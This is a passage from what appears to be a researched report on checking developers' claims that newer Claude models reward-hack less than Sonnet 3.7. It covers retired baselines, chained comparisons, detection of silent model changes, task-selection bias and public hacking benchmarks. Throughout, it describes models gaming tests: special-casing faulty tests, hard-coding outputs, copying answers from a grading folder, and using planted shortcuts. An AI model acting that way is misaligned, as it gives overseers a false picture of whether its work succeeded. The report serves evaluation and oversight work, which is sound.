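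These are good reasons not to sell every old model to everyone forever, but a checker needs much less. A thousand runs on a baseline might take a few days, and the developer could limit access to approved testers. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the promise to keep the weights but also wanted practical ways to preserve some form of access.

It is less clear how much occasional access would save. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one person suggested restarting old models from time to time, and another expected this to cost nearly as much as running them continuously. A reply said that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would need very little computing power unless reinstalling the old software was difficult. None of the commenters gave figures. The Opus 3 arrangement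 at least shows that Anthropic can offer a retired model on request.

### Substitutes for a missing baseline

The best substitute is a copy of the model on another host, because the checker can still choose the tasks and the scoring method and see every output. The host's software or filters may differ from the developer's, so it is best to run the successor there too. For Sonnet 3.7 this option is probably no longer available, although AWS lets customers make private arrangements with a model's developer after the end date.

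If no copy is available, the developer can run the baseline on the checker's tasks. This still allows new tasks, but the checker has to trust the developer to run the right model and return every result. Some precautions help:

- Agree on the tasks, prompts, harness and number of runs beforehand.
- Ask the developer to run the successor in the same batch.
- Ask for complete transcripts and score them independently.
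- Include a few tasks for which someone saved the baseline's outputs while it was public. If the hack rate on those tasks is very different now, something about the model or its setup has changed.

The developer will have seen the tasks by the end of the check, so the checker should not count on them as secret tests for the developer's next model.

Nobody can add tasks to saved outputs, but a checker can use them without the developer's cooperation and score them again with a better judge. If the original tasks and harness still work, the checker can also run the successor on them and compare the two models' outputs. The saved material must include the full transcripts. With only a published hack rate, the checker can't rescore the earlier model's outputs and would have to reproduce the original scorer exactly to compare the two models.

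### Chaining two comparisons

The weakest substitute is a chain through a third model. Suppose an old study found that model B hacked 50% less than model A, which has since disappeared. A checker now finds that model C hacks 40% less than model B. The two reductions do not add up to 90%. B's rate is 0.5 times A's and C's rate is 0.6 times B's, so the rates multiply:

combined reduction = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%

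The uncertainty also builds up. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of each ratio, because multiplying ratios then becomes adding logarithms. Suppose that each log ratio has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.2. If the two studies are independent:

combined standard error = √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28

The natural logarithm of 0.3 is −1.20. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval from −1.76 to −0.65. Exponentiating these limits gives a hack rate for C between 0.17 and 0.52 times A's, a reduction of 48% to 83%. A direct comparison of A and C with a standard error of 0.2 would have given 56% to 80%.

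If the true rates were 40% for A, 20% for B and 12% for C, even a standard error of 0.2 would require about 140 runs per model to compare A with B and about 280 per model to compare B with C. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which repeated attempts at the same few tasks are not.

The calculation also assumes that both links use the same tasks, scorer, prompt and harness. If they differ, the checker has to assume that B would have hacked 50% less than A on the second set of tasks too, and cannot test that with A gone. Model B must also have stayed the same between the two studies.

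Anthropic's published rates show how unreliable chaining can be. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4 with both Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, but changed its hack-prone tasks between the two comparisons. Chaining the judge's rates gives a 99.4% reduction from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, while chaining the hidden-test rates gives about 90%. The first figure means that Sonnet 4.5 hacks about 1/150 as often as Sonnet 3.7, and the second means about 1/10 as often. A checker could report that hacking probably fell a great deal, but should not quote either percentage as a measurement.

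Any model that both studies ran can serve as the linking model, whatever its developer or release date. An open-weight model is a particularly good choice because anyone can download it and keep a copy for as long as needed. AWS plans to drop DeepSeek-R1 from Bedrock in March 2027, for example, but people who have downloaded its weights can keep running it. A checker who includes the same open-weight model in every test will always be able to link earlier tests to later ones.

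### What to save on a successor's release day

A checker who acts on the day a successor comes out will rarely need any of these substitutes, because the earlier model is usually still available then and the developer has just published its claim.

1. Run both models on the same tasks within a few days of each other, and run an open-weight model alongside them.
2. Run the baseline on more tasks than the first comparison needs. The extra outputs may be the only way to answer a question that comes up after it retires.
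3. Save complete transcripts, including instructions, tool calls, edited files, test results, refusals and runs that timed out. Labels alone are not enough, because a later checker may define a hack differently.
4. Use the default sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Anthropic's newest API version rejects requests that set the temperature, the best known of these settings, so nobody could match a baseline run at a special temperature with a newer model there.
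5. Save the tasks, hidden tests, scorer and harness in a form that will still run, with the version of every piece of software they need.
6. Record the full dated model names, the host and region, the API version and the time of each run.
7. Download the system card and the deprecation page. Anthropic has changed both a published hack rate and its definition of "deprecated" since it made the original claim.
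8. Keep everything on independent storage. OpenAI scheduled its own evaluation dashboard to close on November 30, 2026, and results stored only there could go with it.
9. Put the baseline's earliest retirement date in a calendar. OpenAI includes shutdown dates in the model list that its API returns, so a short script can watch for changes.
10. If a copy is on Bedrock, send it a small request every week. This should prevent AWS from cutting off access for inactivity.

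## Confirming that a model name still serves the same model

A checker who can still send requests to both models has to confirm that neither has changed since the developer tested it. Developers generally promise to keep a dated model's weights fixed, but they can change the software, settings and filters around the weights without changing the name. Comparing new outputs with saved ones costs very little and reveals many of these changes, though it can't prove that nothing has changed.

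A change in either model alters the relative reduction. If a new setting lowers the baseline's hack rate from 40% to 30% before the checker tests it, a successor with a 20% hack rate will show a reduction of 33% instead of 50%, and the checker may wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated.

### What can change

A hosted model is a stack of components that the provider assembles for each request, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe it. Any of them can change while the name stays the same:

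- Weights. In April 2025, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout.
- System prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to the user's request. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with altered system prompts, because of rogue employees or bad updates.
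- Filters, which block some requests and answers. A stricter filter could turn a run that would have been a hack into a refusal.
- Sampling defaults, which apply when the user doesn't choose the sampling settings.
- Numerical precision. Storing the weights with fewer digits, known as quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its outputs.
- Serving software, which includes the code that picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's probabilities.
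- Routing. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

On May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic also lowered the default top_p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99, according to its *Release Notes*. At 0.99, the software ignores the least likely tokens, which fall outside the top 99% of the probability. Anthropic wanted better answers and fewer tool errors. But if someone had saved Claude Sonnet 3.7's outputs before that day and compared them with the new models' outputs, using default settings both times, the sampling rules would have differed as well as the models. Setting top_p to 0.999 for the new models would have removed that difference.

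### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a version of a model that the provider presents as fixed. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot, and the provider can change which one. OpenAI often does this with its alias chat-latest. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an update on November 24, 2026 and warns that the underlying snapshot will change regularly. OpenAI also updated the alias on October 7, and an older copy of the *Changelog* lists an update on June 24. In June the alias pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by October it pointed to the latest model for paying users. A hack rate for chat-latest therefore means little without the date it was measured.

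A Claude model name without a date can be an alias or a fixed version, depending on the model's generation. Before the 4.6 generation, undated names are aliases, so claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. From 4.6 onwards, undated names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 are fixed versions. Anthropic's *Models overview* from September 2025 says that the company usually moved aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. Two checkers using the same alias on different days that week could have reached different models.

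In September 2025, Anthropic told customers that models with the same snapshot date were "identical across all platforms and do not change". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* now promises only that the weights stay fixed for each model name. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Customers have to rely on Anthropic's assurance that the weights are the same.

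### OpenAI's fingerprint codes

Some of OpenAI's responses include a field called system_fingerprint, a code for the backend configuration that handled the request. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, tells developers to use this field to monitor backend changes. A checker could compare codes from two dates if the code stayed the same until something important changed.

In practice the codes vary constantly. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported two different codes from four requests to the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 codes between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent one fixed prompt in batches of 100, always from the same account, at temperature 0 and with the same random seed, so the variation had to come from OpenAI's side. Each model name received 11,600 requests:

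| Model name | Type | Different codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even for the most stable snapshot, two requests picked at random from those two months had less than a one-in-five chance of returning the same code, so a new code is not useful evidence that the model has changed.

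These results do not show that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the code covers, and Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes without reporting whether the answers differed between them. OpenAI might run the same weights on many groups of servers with slightly different software, each group with its own code, and the hack rate could be the same on all of them.

The codes seem to distinguish between models. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot it points to, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. If every code for a name changed at once, a checker would have good reason to suspect a new model. But the codes may not be available for much longer, because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

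### Comparing two samples of outputs

The alternative is to compare the outputs themselves. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so two samples will differ even if nothing has changed, and the checker has to find out whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this:

1. Collect about ten completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts as a reference. Later, collect the same number from the model under test. With 25 prompts, that makes 250 completions per sample.
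2. Take pairs of completions of the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Calculate the distance between the samples from the average matches:

   distance = match within the old sample + match within the new sample − 2 × match between the samples

4. Pool all the completions, divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the model's outputs have changed.

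If completions match at 40% of positions within each sample but at only 30% between the samples, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If nothing has changed, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy, and step 4 is a permutation test.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on open-weight models that they had altered themselves. With ten completions per prompt, it detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. It detected light fine-tuning (extra training on a small dataset) more than half the time, even when the training data was unrelated to the test prompts.

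"Model Equality Testing" reports tests from the summer of 2024 that compared 31 endpoints, each serving a Llama model on one of nine commercial hosts, with the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints deviated from Meta's weights. The tests used a strict 1% significance threshold, so fewer than one deviation would be expected by chance. Some endpoints' outputs differed from those of Meta's version about as much as a different model's would.

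Amazon Bedrock was one of the two hosts with the most deviating endpoints. That is a reason for caution for anyone who has to run a retired baseline there, although the study tested Llama models, not Claude. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of the company.

Meta's weights are public, so Gao and colleagues could generate a reference sample at any time. For a closed model, the reference has to be a sample that someone saved earlier from the same service. Claude Opus 4.6 is still available, for example, but a checker who starts today can test whether it has changed since Anthropic published the model's hack rates in April 2026 only if somebody saved suitable outputs from that time.

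A significant result doesn't mean the hack rate has changed. On a set of programming problems, differences in distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. The link between distance and hacking could be weaker or stronger, and a checker can only find out by rerunning some of the hacking tasks.

### Watching prompts that are nearly tied

Chauvin and colleagues developed a more sensitive method, called B3IT. At temperature 0, a model is supposed to choose its most probable next token every time. On some prompts, the two most probable tokens are practically tied, and tiny rounding differences decide which one the model outputs. A very small change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. Chauvin and colleagues show mathematically that as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes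 extremely easy to detect on a tied prompt and almost impossible to detect on a prompt where one token is clearly the most probable.

The procedure is simple:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of these prompts 50 times and save the first token of every answer.
3. To check for a change, send five of the prompts three times each and compare the mix of answers with the saved one.

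One prompt would not be enough. If two tokens are equally likely, all three requests return the same one a quarter of the time, even when the model has not changed. Averaging over five prompts makes false alarms less likely.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open-weight models that they had altered by known amounts. It had an AUC of 0.9, meaning it ranked a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Hourly checks for a year would cost $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices. The best version of Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67. These results come from B3IT's developers, and the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters.

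They also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One occurred when Together AI replaced the Mistral model, which the company had announced in its changelog. The others may be real too, but a harmless cause is hard to rule out without access to the servers.

The price difference matters when monitoring hundreds of models every hour. For a two-week comparison of two models, either method costs far less than the hacking runs, so the choice depends on which one the service allows. B3IT needs a temperature at or near 0, which the newest version of Anthropic's API does not let users set. It also requires access to the first token the model produces, which some services hide when the model reasons before answering. Model Equality Testing works at the default temperature and with ordinary prompts, so it suits more of the current models.

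Probing at the temperature used for the hacking tasks also tests the model under the same conditions as the real runs. Providers sometimes have special code for temperature 0. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company discovered in December 2024 that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at that setting, and added a workaround. A checker who probes at 0 but runs the hacking tasks at 1 could detect a fault that never affected the tasks, or miss one that did.

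### Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's servers had three overlapping faults in the late summer of 2025, and they affected both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The company described them after users had complained for weeks about poor answers:

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5. Fix released September 4 and fully in place by September 16 |
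| Servers sometimes produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 for the Opus models, August 25 to September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From August 25 or 26. Anthropic withdrew the code on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

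Sonnet 3.7 is not on Anthropic's list of affected models. Anyone who checked the 67% and 69% claims in late August may therefore have compared an unaffected baseline with affected successors. Anthropic's corrected hack rates were probably not affected, because Anthropic had published them by August 5.

The faults could have raised or lowered a measured hack rate. A syntax error usually makes a program fail every test, including the visible ones, so a hidden-test scorer no longer counts it as a suspected hack and the rate falls. But in an agentic task the model tries again after a failure, and Anthropic had found that Sonnet 3.7 tended to special-case tests after several failed attempts. If the newer models had some of the same tendency, the extra failures would have raised their rates. An error that affected only unusual inputs could also have made an honest solution look like a hack.

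The effect could be large. Suppose the baseline hacks in 45% of runs and the successor in 15%, a reduction of 67%, and a fault affects 16% of the successor's runs. If none of the affected runs ends in a hack, the successor's measured rate is 12.6% and the reduction is 72%. If half of them do, the rate is 20.6% and the reduction is 54%. These hack rates are invented, but 16% is the share of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, on August 31, up from 0.8% at first.

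An agentic run may involve dozens of requests, so a fault in 0.8% of requests could affect many runs. If the fault had struck each request independently, a run with 50 requests would have had a 33% chance of at least one faulty request. The fault hit fewer runs than this but affected more requests in each, because the routing was "sticky" and a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

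A small set of probes would probably have missed the fault in its early weeks. When 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, those servers would have produced only about two of the 250 completions in a Model Equality Testing sample. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Public notices came late and were not entirely reliable. In *14 posts tagged "claude-4"*, the blogger Simon Willison quotes a notice from the end of August about 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. Anthropic took longer to report the routing fault, first giving its dates in *Model output quality* (2025) on September 9, five weeks after it began. That notice gave September 4 as the end date, but the later postmortem shows that the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's servers until September 16. A checker who trusted the notice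 could have restarted the Sonnet 4 runs too early.

The same snapshot was also more reliable on some hosts than on others, although Anthropic's documentation at the time described it as identical everywhere. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The other two faults did not affect either host.

### Why no black-box test can prove identity

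Both detection methods assume that the provider isn't trying to fool the tester. An outside tester sees only the answers to the prompts it sends. A provider that recognises those prompts can tune a new version until it gives the old answers to them, or pass them to the old version, while everyone else gets something different. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that even unlimited requests would not solve this, because the provider has prepared for the exact comparison the tester makes.

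The provider may find the test prompts easy to recognise, because researchers publish some of them and few ordinary customers repeatedly send one-word prompts at temperature 0. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the prompts into a public set, which lets others repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If the answers to the public prompts stay the same while the answers to the private ones change, the provider may have adapted to the public set. Ristea and Mavroudis also recommend sending requests from several accounts and locations and making them look like normal traffic.

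Keeping the prompts private makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. The checker must send each prompt at least twice, once for the reference and once for the comparison, and a provider that keeps its logs could spot the repeat. Proving that the model is the same requires the provider's cooperation, for example through hardware attestation, in which the servers sign a record of the software and weights they ran.

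If the model behind a name has changed, routine maintenance is a more likely cause than deception. But a developer that has advertised a reduction has a motive to protect that claim, and could do so by making the earlier model hack more or the newer one hack less. So a checker should test both models for changes.

### A protocol for detecting drift

1. Use snapshot names, not aliases. If old results have only an alias, find out which snapshot it pointed to at the time. Anthropic's Models API shows where an alias points today, which may not be the same.
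2. Save reference outputs from both models as early as possible, ideally on the successor's release day. Use about 25 prompts with at least ten completions each, and include some prompts that resemble the hacking tasks. Keep some of the prompts private.
3. Collect a second reference sample a day or two later and compare it with the first. If the test already reports a change, it may be reacting to normal variation between servers, and the checker should adjust it before relying on it.
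4. Use the same host, region and settings for the probes as for the hacking runs. Set top_p explicitly if the service allows it. Otherwise, record the default that applied on the day.
5. Interleave the two models. Run both on the same task within a few minutes of each other, in random order, instead of finishing the baseline before starting the successor. A change that affects both models equally will then distort the comparison less.
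6. Repeat the same probes at the start and end of the runs, and every day if the runs take longer than a few days. Interleaving does not cancel a fault that affects only one model, as in August 2025, so the checker needs to know when each model changed.
7. Allow for repeated testing. Two models with two comparisons each make four tests, and at a 5% threshold the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A 1% threshold brings it down to about 4%, but it also makes real changes harder to detect.
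8. Log every request, not just every run, and include the settings, any error and OpenAI's fingerprint code where there is one. If a developer later announces a fault, the log will show which runs it could have affected.
9. If a hosted model acts as the judge, probe it in the same way, because it can drift too.
10. Decide before the first run what to do about an alarm. A sensible rule is to repeat the probe, rerun some of the hacking tasks on both models, and report the results from before and after the change separately.
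11. Check the provider's status page and release notes when the runs end, and again about six weeks later. In 2025, a checker who looked only once in August would not have found the routing fault.
12. If the probes find nothing, report that the test detected no change, and give the number of prompts and completions. Don't report that the model was the same.

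## Choosing tasks when the developer's own are undisclosed

A checker with working access to both models still needs tasks to run them on. Anthropic has described how it built the tasks behind the 67% and 69% figures but has not released them, so outsiders have to use substitutes. The choice of tasks can greatly change the measured reduction. When Anthropic revised its own tasks four months after the original claim, the average reduction for Claude Opus 4 fell to 54%, and one of the evaluations no longer showed any reduction.

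### What Anthropic discloses about its tasks

In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic describes three sets of tasks:

| Task set | What Anthropic discloses | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks | They are difficult problems from the pool it trains on, hand-picked because Sonnet 3.7 tended to game them. Each has a reasonable honest solution | The problems, their number, the rule for picking them, the hidden tests |
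| Impossible tasks | They imitate real user requests and contain a hidden defect. The model works in a sandbox that accepts all its actions. The card includes the anti-hack prompt and one worked example | The other tasks, their number, the mix of defects |
| Training environments | The hack rates in two environments | What the tasks are, and why it chose these two |

Anthropic also withholds the number of runs, the judge's instructions and any measure of the judge's accuracy.

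The impossible tasks are the easiest to imitate because Anthropic gives a worked example, the integral problem with a faulty fourth test, and shows attempts at it by both Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Without the anti-hack prompt, Opus 4 also added a special case for the faulty test, but it told the user that the expected value looked wrong. With the prompt, it left its correct solution alone and reported the test. A checker who copies this design has to decide whether a special case counts as a hack when the model discloses it. Anthropic calls it special-casing but has not published the rule its judge applied.

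Nobody outside the company can copy the hack-prone tasks in the same way, because they come from Anthropic's own training problems.

### The second version of the tasks

Anthropic used revised tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and reran the earlier models on them. The Sonnet 4.5 system card confirms the figures that Gabor and colleagues quoted for Sonnet 4. That model's hacking rate on the hack-prone tasks rose when measured by the judge but fell when measured by the hidden tests.

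Anthropic lists these changes:

- It added hack-prone problems from the same training pool, this time ones on which Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had hacked.
- The hidden tests now cover only some of the hack-prone problems, and they are altered copies of the visible tests. Anthropic also fixed a couple of bugs that had made hack rates look slightly too high.
- The impossible problems are the same, but the models now attempt them in a simpler harness instead of Claude Code. Anthropic found that parts of Claude Code had made models less likely to hack.
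- One figure replaces the two training environments. For every model in both cards, it equals the old rate for environment 1.

Both cards include Sonnet 3.7, so the reductions can be compared. In each cell below, the first number is from the corrected Claude 4 card and the second is from the Sonnet 4.5 card. The averages and reductions are calculated.

| Evaluation | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4's reduction | Sonnet 4's reduction |
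|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-prone tasks, judge | 44% → 64% | 9% → 16% | 4% → 14% | 80% → 75% | 91% → 78% |
| Hack-prone tasks, hidden tests | 23% → 41% | 13% → 6% | 12% → 5% | 43% → 85% | 48% → 88% |
| Impossible tasks, no added prompt | 78% → 85% | 51% → 85% | 51% → 70% | 35% → 0% | 35% → 18% |
| Impossible tasks, anti-hack prompt | 80% → 85% | 19% → 30% | 7% → 28% | 76% → 65% | 91% → 67% |
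| Training environment | 54% → 54% | 15% → 15% | 13% → 13% | 72% → 72% | 76% → 76% |
| Average of the five | 56% → 66% | 21% → 30% | 17% → 26% | 62% → 54% | 69% → 60% |

Anthropic says that the new rates are higher across the board but that "comparative results between models have not changed". That is only loosely true. Both newer models still hack less than Sonnet 3.7 on average, but their hidden-test rates fell by more than half, and without the anti-hack prompt Opus 4 now hacks on the impossible tasks at the same rate as Sonnet 3.7.

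These averages are the closest thing to a repeat of the original measurement, and they come from the company that made the claim. The row for impossible tasks with no added prompt is the most useful for a checker because its problems did not change. Anthropic attributes the higher rates in that row mainly to the new harness. An outsider who obtained the original problems but ran them in a different harness could therefore get a reduction of 35% or 0% for Opus 4.

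With the new card, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 can also be compared directly instead of through Sonnet 4, because both did the same tasks in the second version. On those tasks, Sonnet 4.5 hacked about 1/64 as often as Sonnet 3.7 according to the judge and 1/41 as often according to the hidden tests. Chaining the comparisons through Sonnet 4 had given estimates of 1/150 and 1/10, respectively.

### Tasks picked because the baseline hacked them

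Anthropic reasonably picked problems that Sonnet 3.7 had gamed, because it wanted an early warning if the new models started doing the same during training. Problems that rarely provoke hacking would not have provided that warning. But a set of problems chosen because one model gamed them tends to exaggerate the difference between that model and any other.

An invented example shows how. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks. The baseline has 200 weak spots, tasks that it hacks with a probability of 0.5, and it hacks each of the other 800 with a probability of 0.05. Its overall hack rate is:

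(200 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 14%

The developer runs the baseline once on every task and keeps the tasks it hacked. On average, that leaves 100 weak spots and 40 other tasks. When the baseline attempts these 140 tasks again, its expected hack rate is:

(100 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.05) ÷ 140 = 37%

A second model is just as prone to hacking, but the tasks it tends to hack are unrelated to those the baseline tends to hack. The 140 tasks are therefore an ordinary sample for this model, and it hacks 14% of them. The developer sees the hacking rate fall from 37% to 14%, an apparent reduction of 62%, although both models hack equally often on the full 1,000 tasks.

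The size of the distortion depends on how many weak spots the two models share:

| Successor | Rate on all 1,000 tasks | Rate on the 140 selected tasks | Apparent reduction | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spots as the baseline | 14% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of its weak spots in common | 14% | 23% | 39% | 0% |
| Unrelated weak spots | 14% | 14% | 62% | 0% |
| Unrelated weak spots, half as prone to hacking | 7% | 7% | 81% | 50% |

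Skipping the second run and counting the run used to select the tasks would be even worse. The baseline's rate would then be 100% by construction, and an equally hack-prone successor would appear to hack 86% less. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this, because its judge flagged Sonnet 3.7 in only 44% of runs on the selected problems.

The Claude 4 card does not contain enough information to estimate the size of this effect. An estimate would require the number of problems Anthropic screened, the number of attempts at each, the rule for keeping a problem, and both models' hack rates on the excluded problems.

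Other evidence suggests that selection does not explain most of the headline reduction. Without the two rows for hack-prone tasks, the four remaining rates in the corrected card still give reductions of 60% for Opus 4 and 66% for Sonnet 4. Selection could have affected these four rates too, since Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the training environments. However, it generated the impossible tasks instead of picking them from Sonnet 3.7's failures.

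The second version of the hack-prone tasks also suggests that the models hack many of the same problems. Anthropic added problems on which Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had hacked, and the hacking rate the judge reported for Sonnet 3.7 rose from 44% to 64%. Unless the judge or the settings also changed, Sonnet 3.7 must have hacked the added problems more often than the old ones. The distortion would then be nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

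The same bias may affect the later comparison between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The second version includes some problems because Sonnet 4 hacked them, but Sonnet 4.5 wasn't used to select any, so the 93% reduction measured by the judge may be too high. Sonnet 4.5 also hacks in different ways. Anthropic reports that hard-coding became much rarer, and that the model more commonly wrote tests that checked a mock-up instead of the real code, or worked around a bug without fixing it. A set of problems chosen because an older model hard-coded solutions to them could miss much of this.

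Checkers can easily introduce this bias by trying some tasks on the baseline and keeping the ones that produce interesting failures. It is safer to fix the task list before running either model, or to select tasks by trying them on a third model. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes finding hard tasks by running a model on each task several times and looking for large variation in its reward. If the reward is pass or fail, the variation is greatest on tasks that the model passes half the time. These tasks are hard for that model, so the model used to select them should be neither the baseline nor the successor.

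### Five public benchmarks

Several published benchmarks can stand in for a developer's undisclosed tasks, including ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and BAITBENCH, which this report has already cited as evidence about prompts and scorers. Two others use fixed rules instead of a judge. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on multi-step jobs, such as searching logs and building data pipelines, with shortcuts like those in ordinary test setups. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text games with planted ways to cheat.

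| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as a hack | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Programming problems with tests that contradict the instructions | Any pass | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7 |
| EvilGenie | 154 hard contest problems, most of them solvable, with the tests in a file the model can read and edit | A judge's label, in the comparison across models | Sonnet 3.7 was a clear outlier on well-specified problems, and rates fell across later Anthropic reasoning models |
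| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Four families of multi-step work with data, logs and code | A match with fixed rules applied to a log of the run | Sonnet 3.7: 3.9%. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5: 0% |
| Hack-Verifiable TextArena | 21 games with planted files or bugs | Use of a planted shortcut, which software detects | GPT-5.4: 8.5%. Sonnet 4.6: 9.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast: 28.5% |
| BAITBENCH | Three kinds of data-modelling task with a shortcut in the data | The average of two judges' labels | Kimi K2.5: 20.8%. Opus 4.6: 76.1% |

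ImpossibleBench has the simplest scoring. Reiter (2025), in *do llms cheat on benchmarks*, gives the example of a test that requires f(2) to equal both 4 and 5, which a model can pass only by cheating. The weakness is that some of these hacks are arguably reasonable. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of them consist of correcting a faulty test, which the instructions forbid but a programmer might welcome. They also consider hacking on solvable problems more worrying, because the model could have solved them honestly.

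The other four benchmarks consist mostly or entirely of tasks that can be completed honestly. In one of Thaman's tasks, the model has to find certain records in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead noticed a folder of grading data and copied the answers from it in two steps. In one version of Wordle in TextArena, the target word is in a file elsewhere on the system, and a bug pads shorter guesses with the correct letters. BAITBENCH hides its shortcuts in the data. In one task, records from the same user or device appear in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent can look up a value it was supposed to predict. This shortcut raises the public score but fails on a hidden set with new users.

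Fixed rules label both models in the same way and don't change over time, as a hosted judge can. But they only find hacks that somebody anticipated. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed hacks, but warns that future models may cheat in ways the rules don't cover. Rules can also count harmless behaviour as hacking. TextArena records a hack as soon as a model opens the hidden solution file, although the instructions don't forbid reading other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity.

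Only ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and Reward Hacking Benchmark have published results for Sonnet 3.7, and Thaman did not test Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. The other two benchmarks cover only later models, so they can help test newer claims but not the original 67% and 69% reductions.

### Baselines that hack too rarely or too often

A checker will struggle to measure a reduction on tasks that the baseline almost never hacks. If the baseline's rate is 0%, the relative reduction is undefined, and the successor can only tie or do worse. If the rate is 1%, the checker would expect only two hacks in 200 baseline runs, with a 13% chance of seeing none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance threshold, the checker would need about 4,700 independent runs per model, compared with about 80 for a fall from 40% to 20%.

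The standard tasks in Reward Hacking Benchmark can't show whether a successor to Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 hacks less, because both models already score 0% on them. Thaman gives an upper confidence limit of 1.3% for that rate, and both models did hack on harder variants, which have more data, decoys and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Sonnet 4.5 hacked in 1.8% of these cases and Opus 4.5 in 1.2%. Sonnet 3.7's rate rose from 3.9% on the standard tasks to 8.2% on the harder ones, so the reduction from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 is 100% on the standard tasks and 78% on the harder ones.

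Tasks that both models nearly always hack also can't reveal a difference between them. If each model cheats whenever an honest solution is impossible, a set of impossible tasks will show no reduction, even if the newer model cheats much less on solvable tasks. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 may have been close to this limit when both had an 85% hacking rate on Anthropic's revised impossible tasks.

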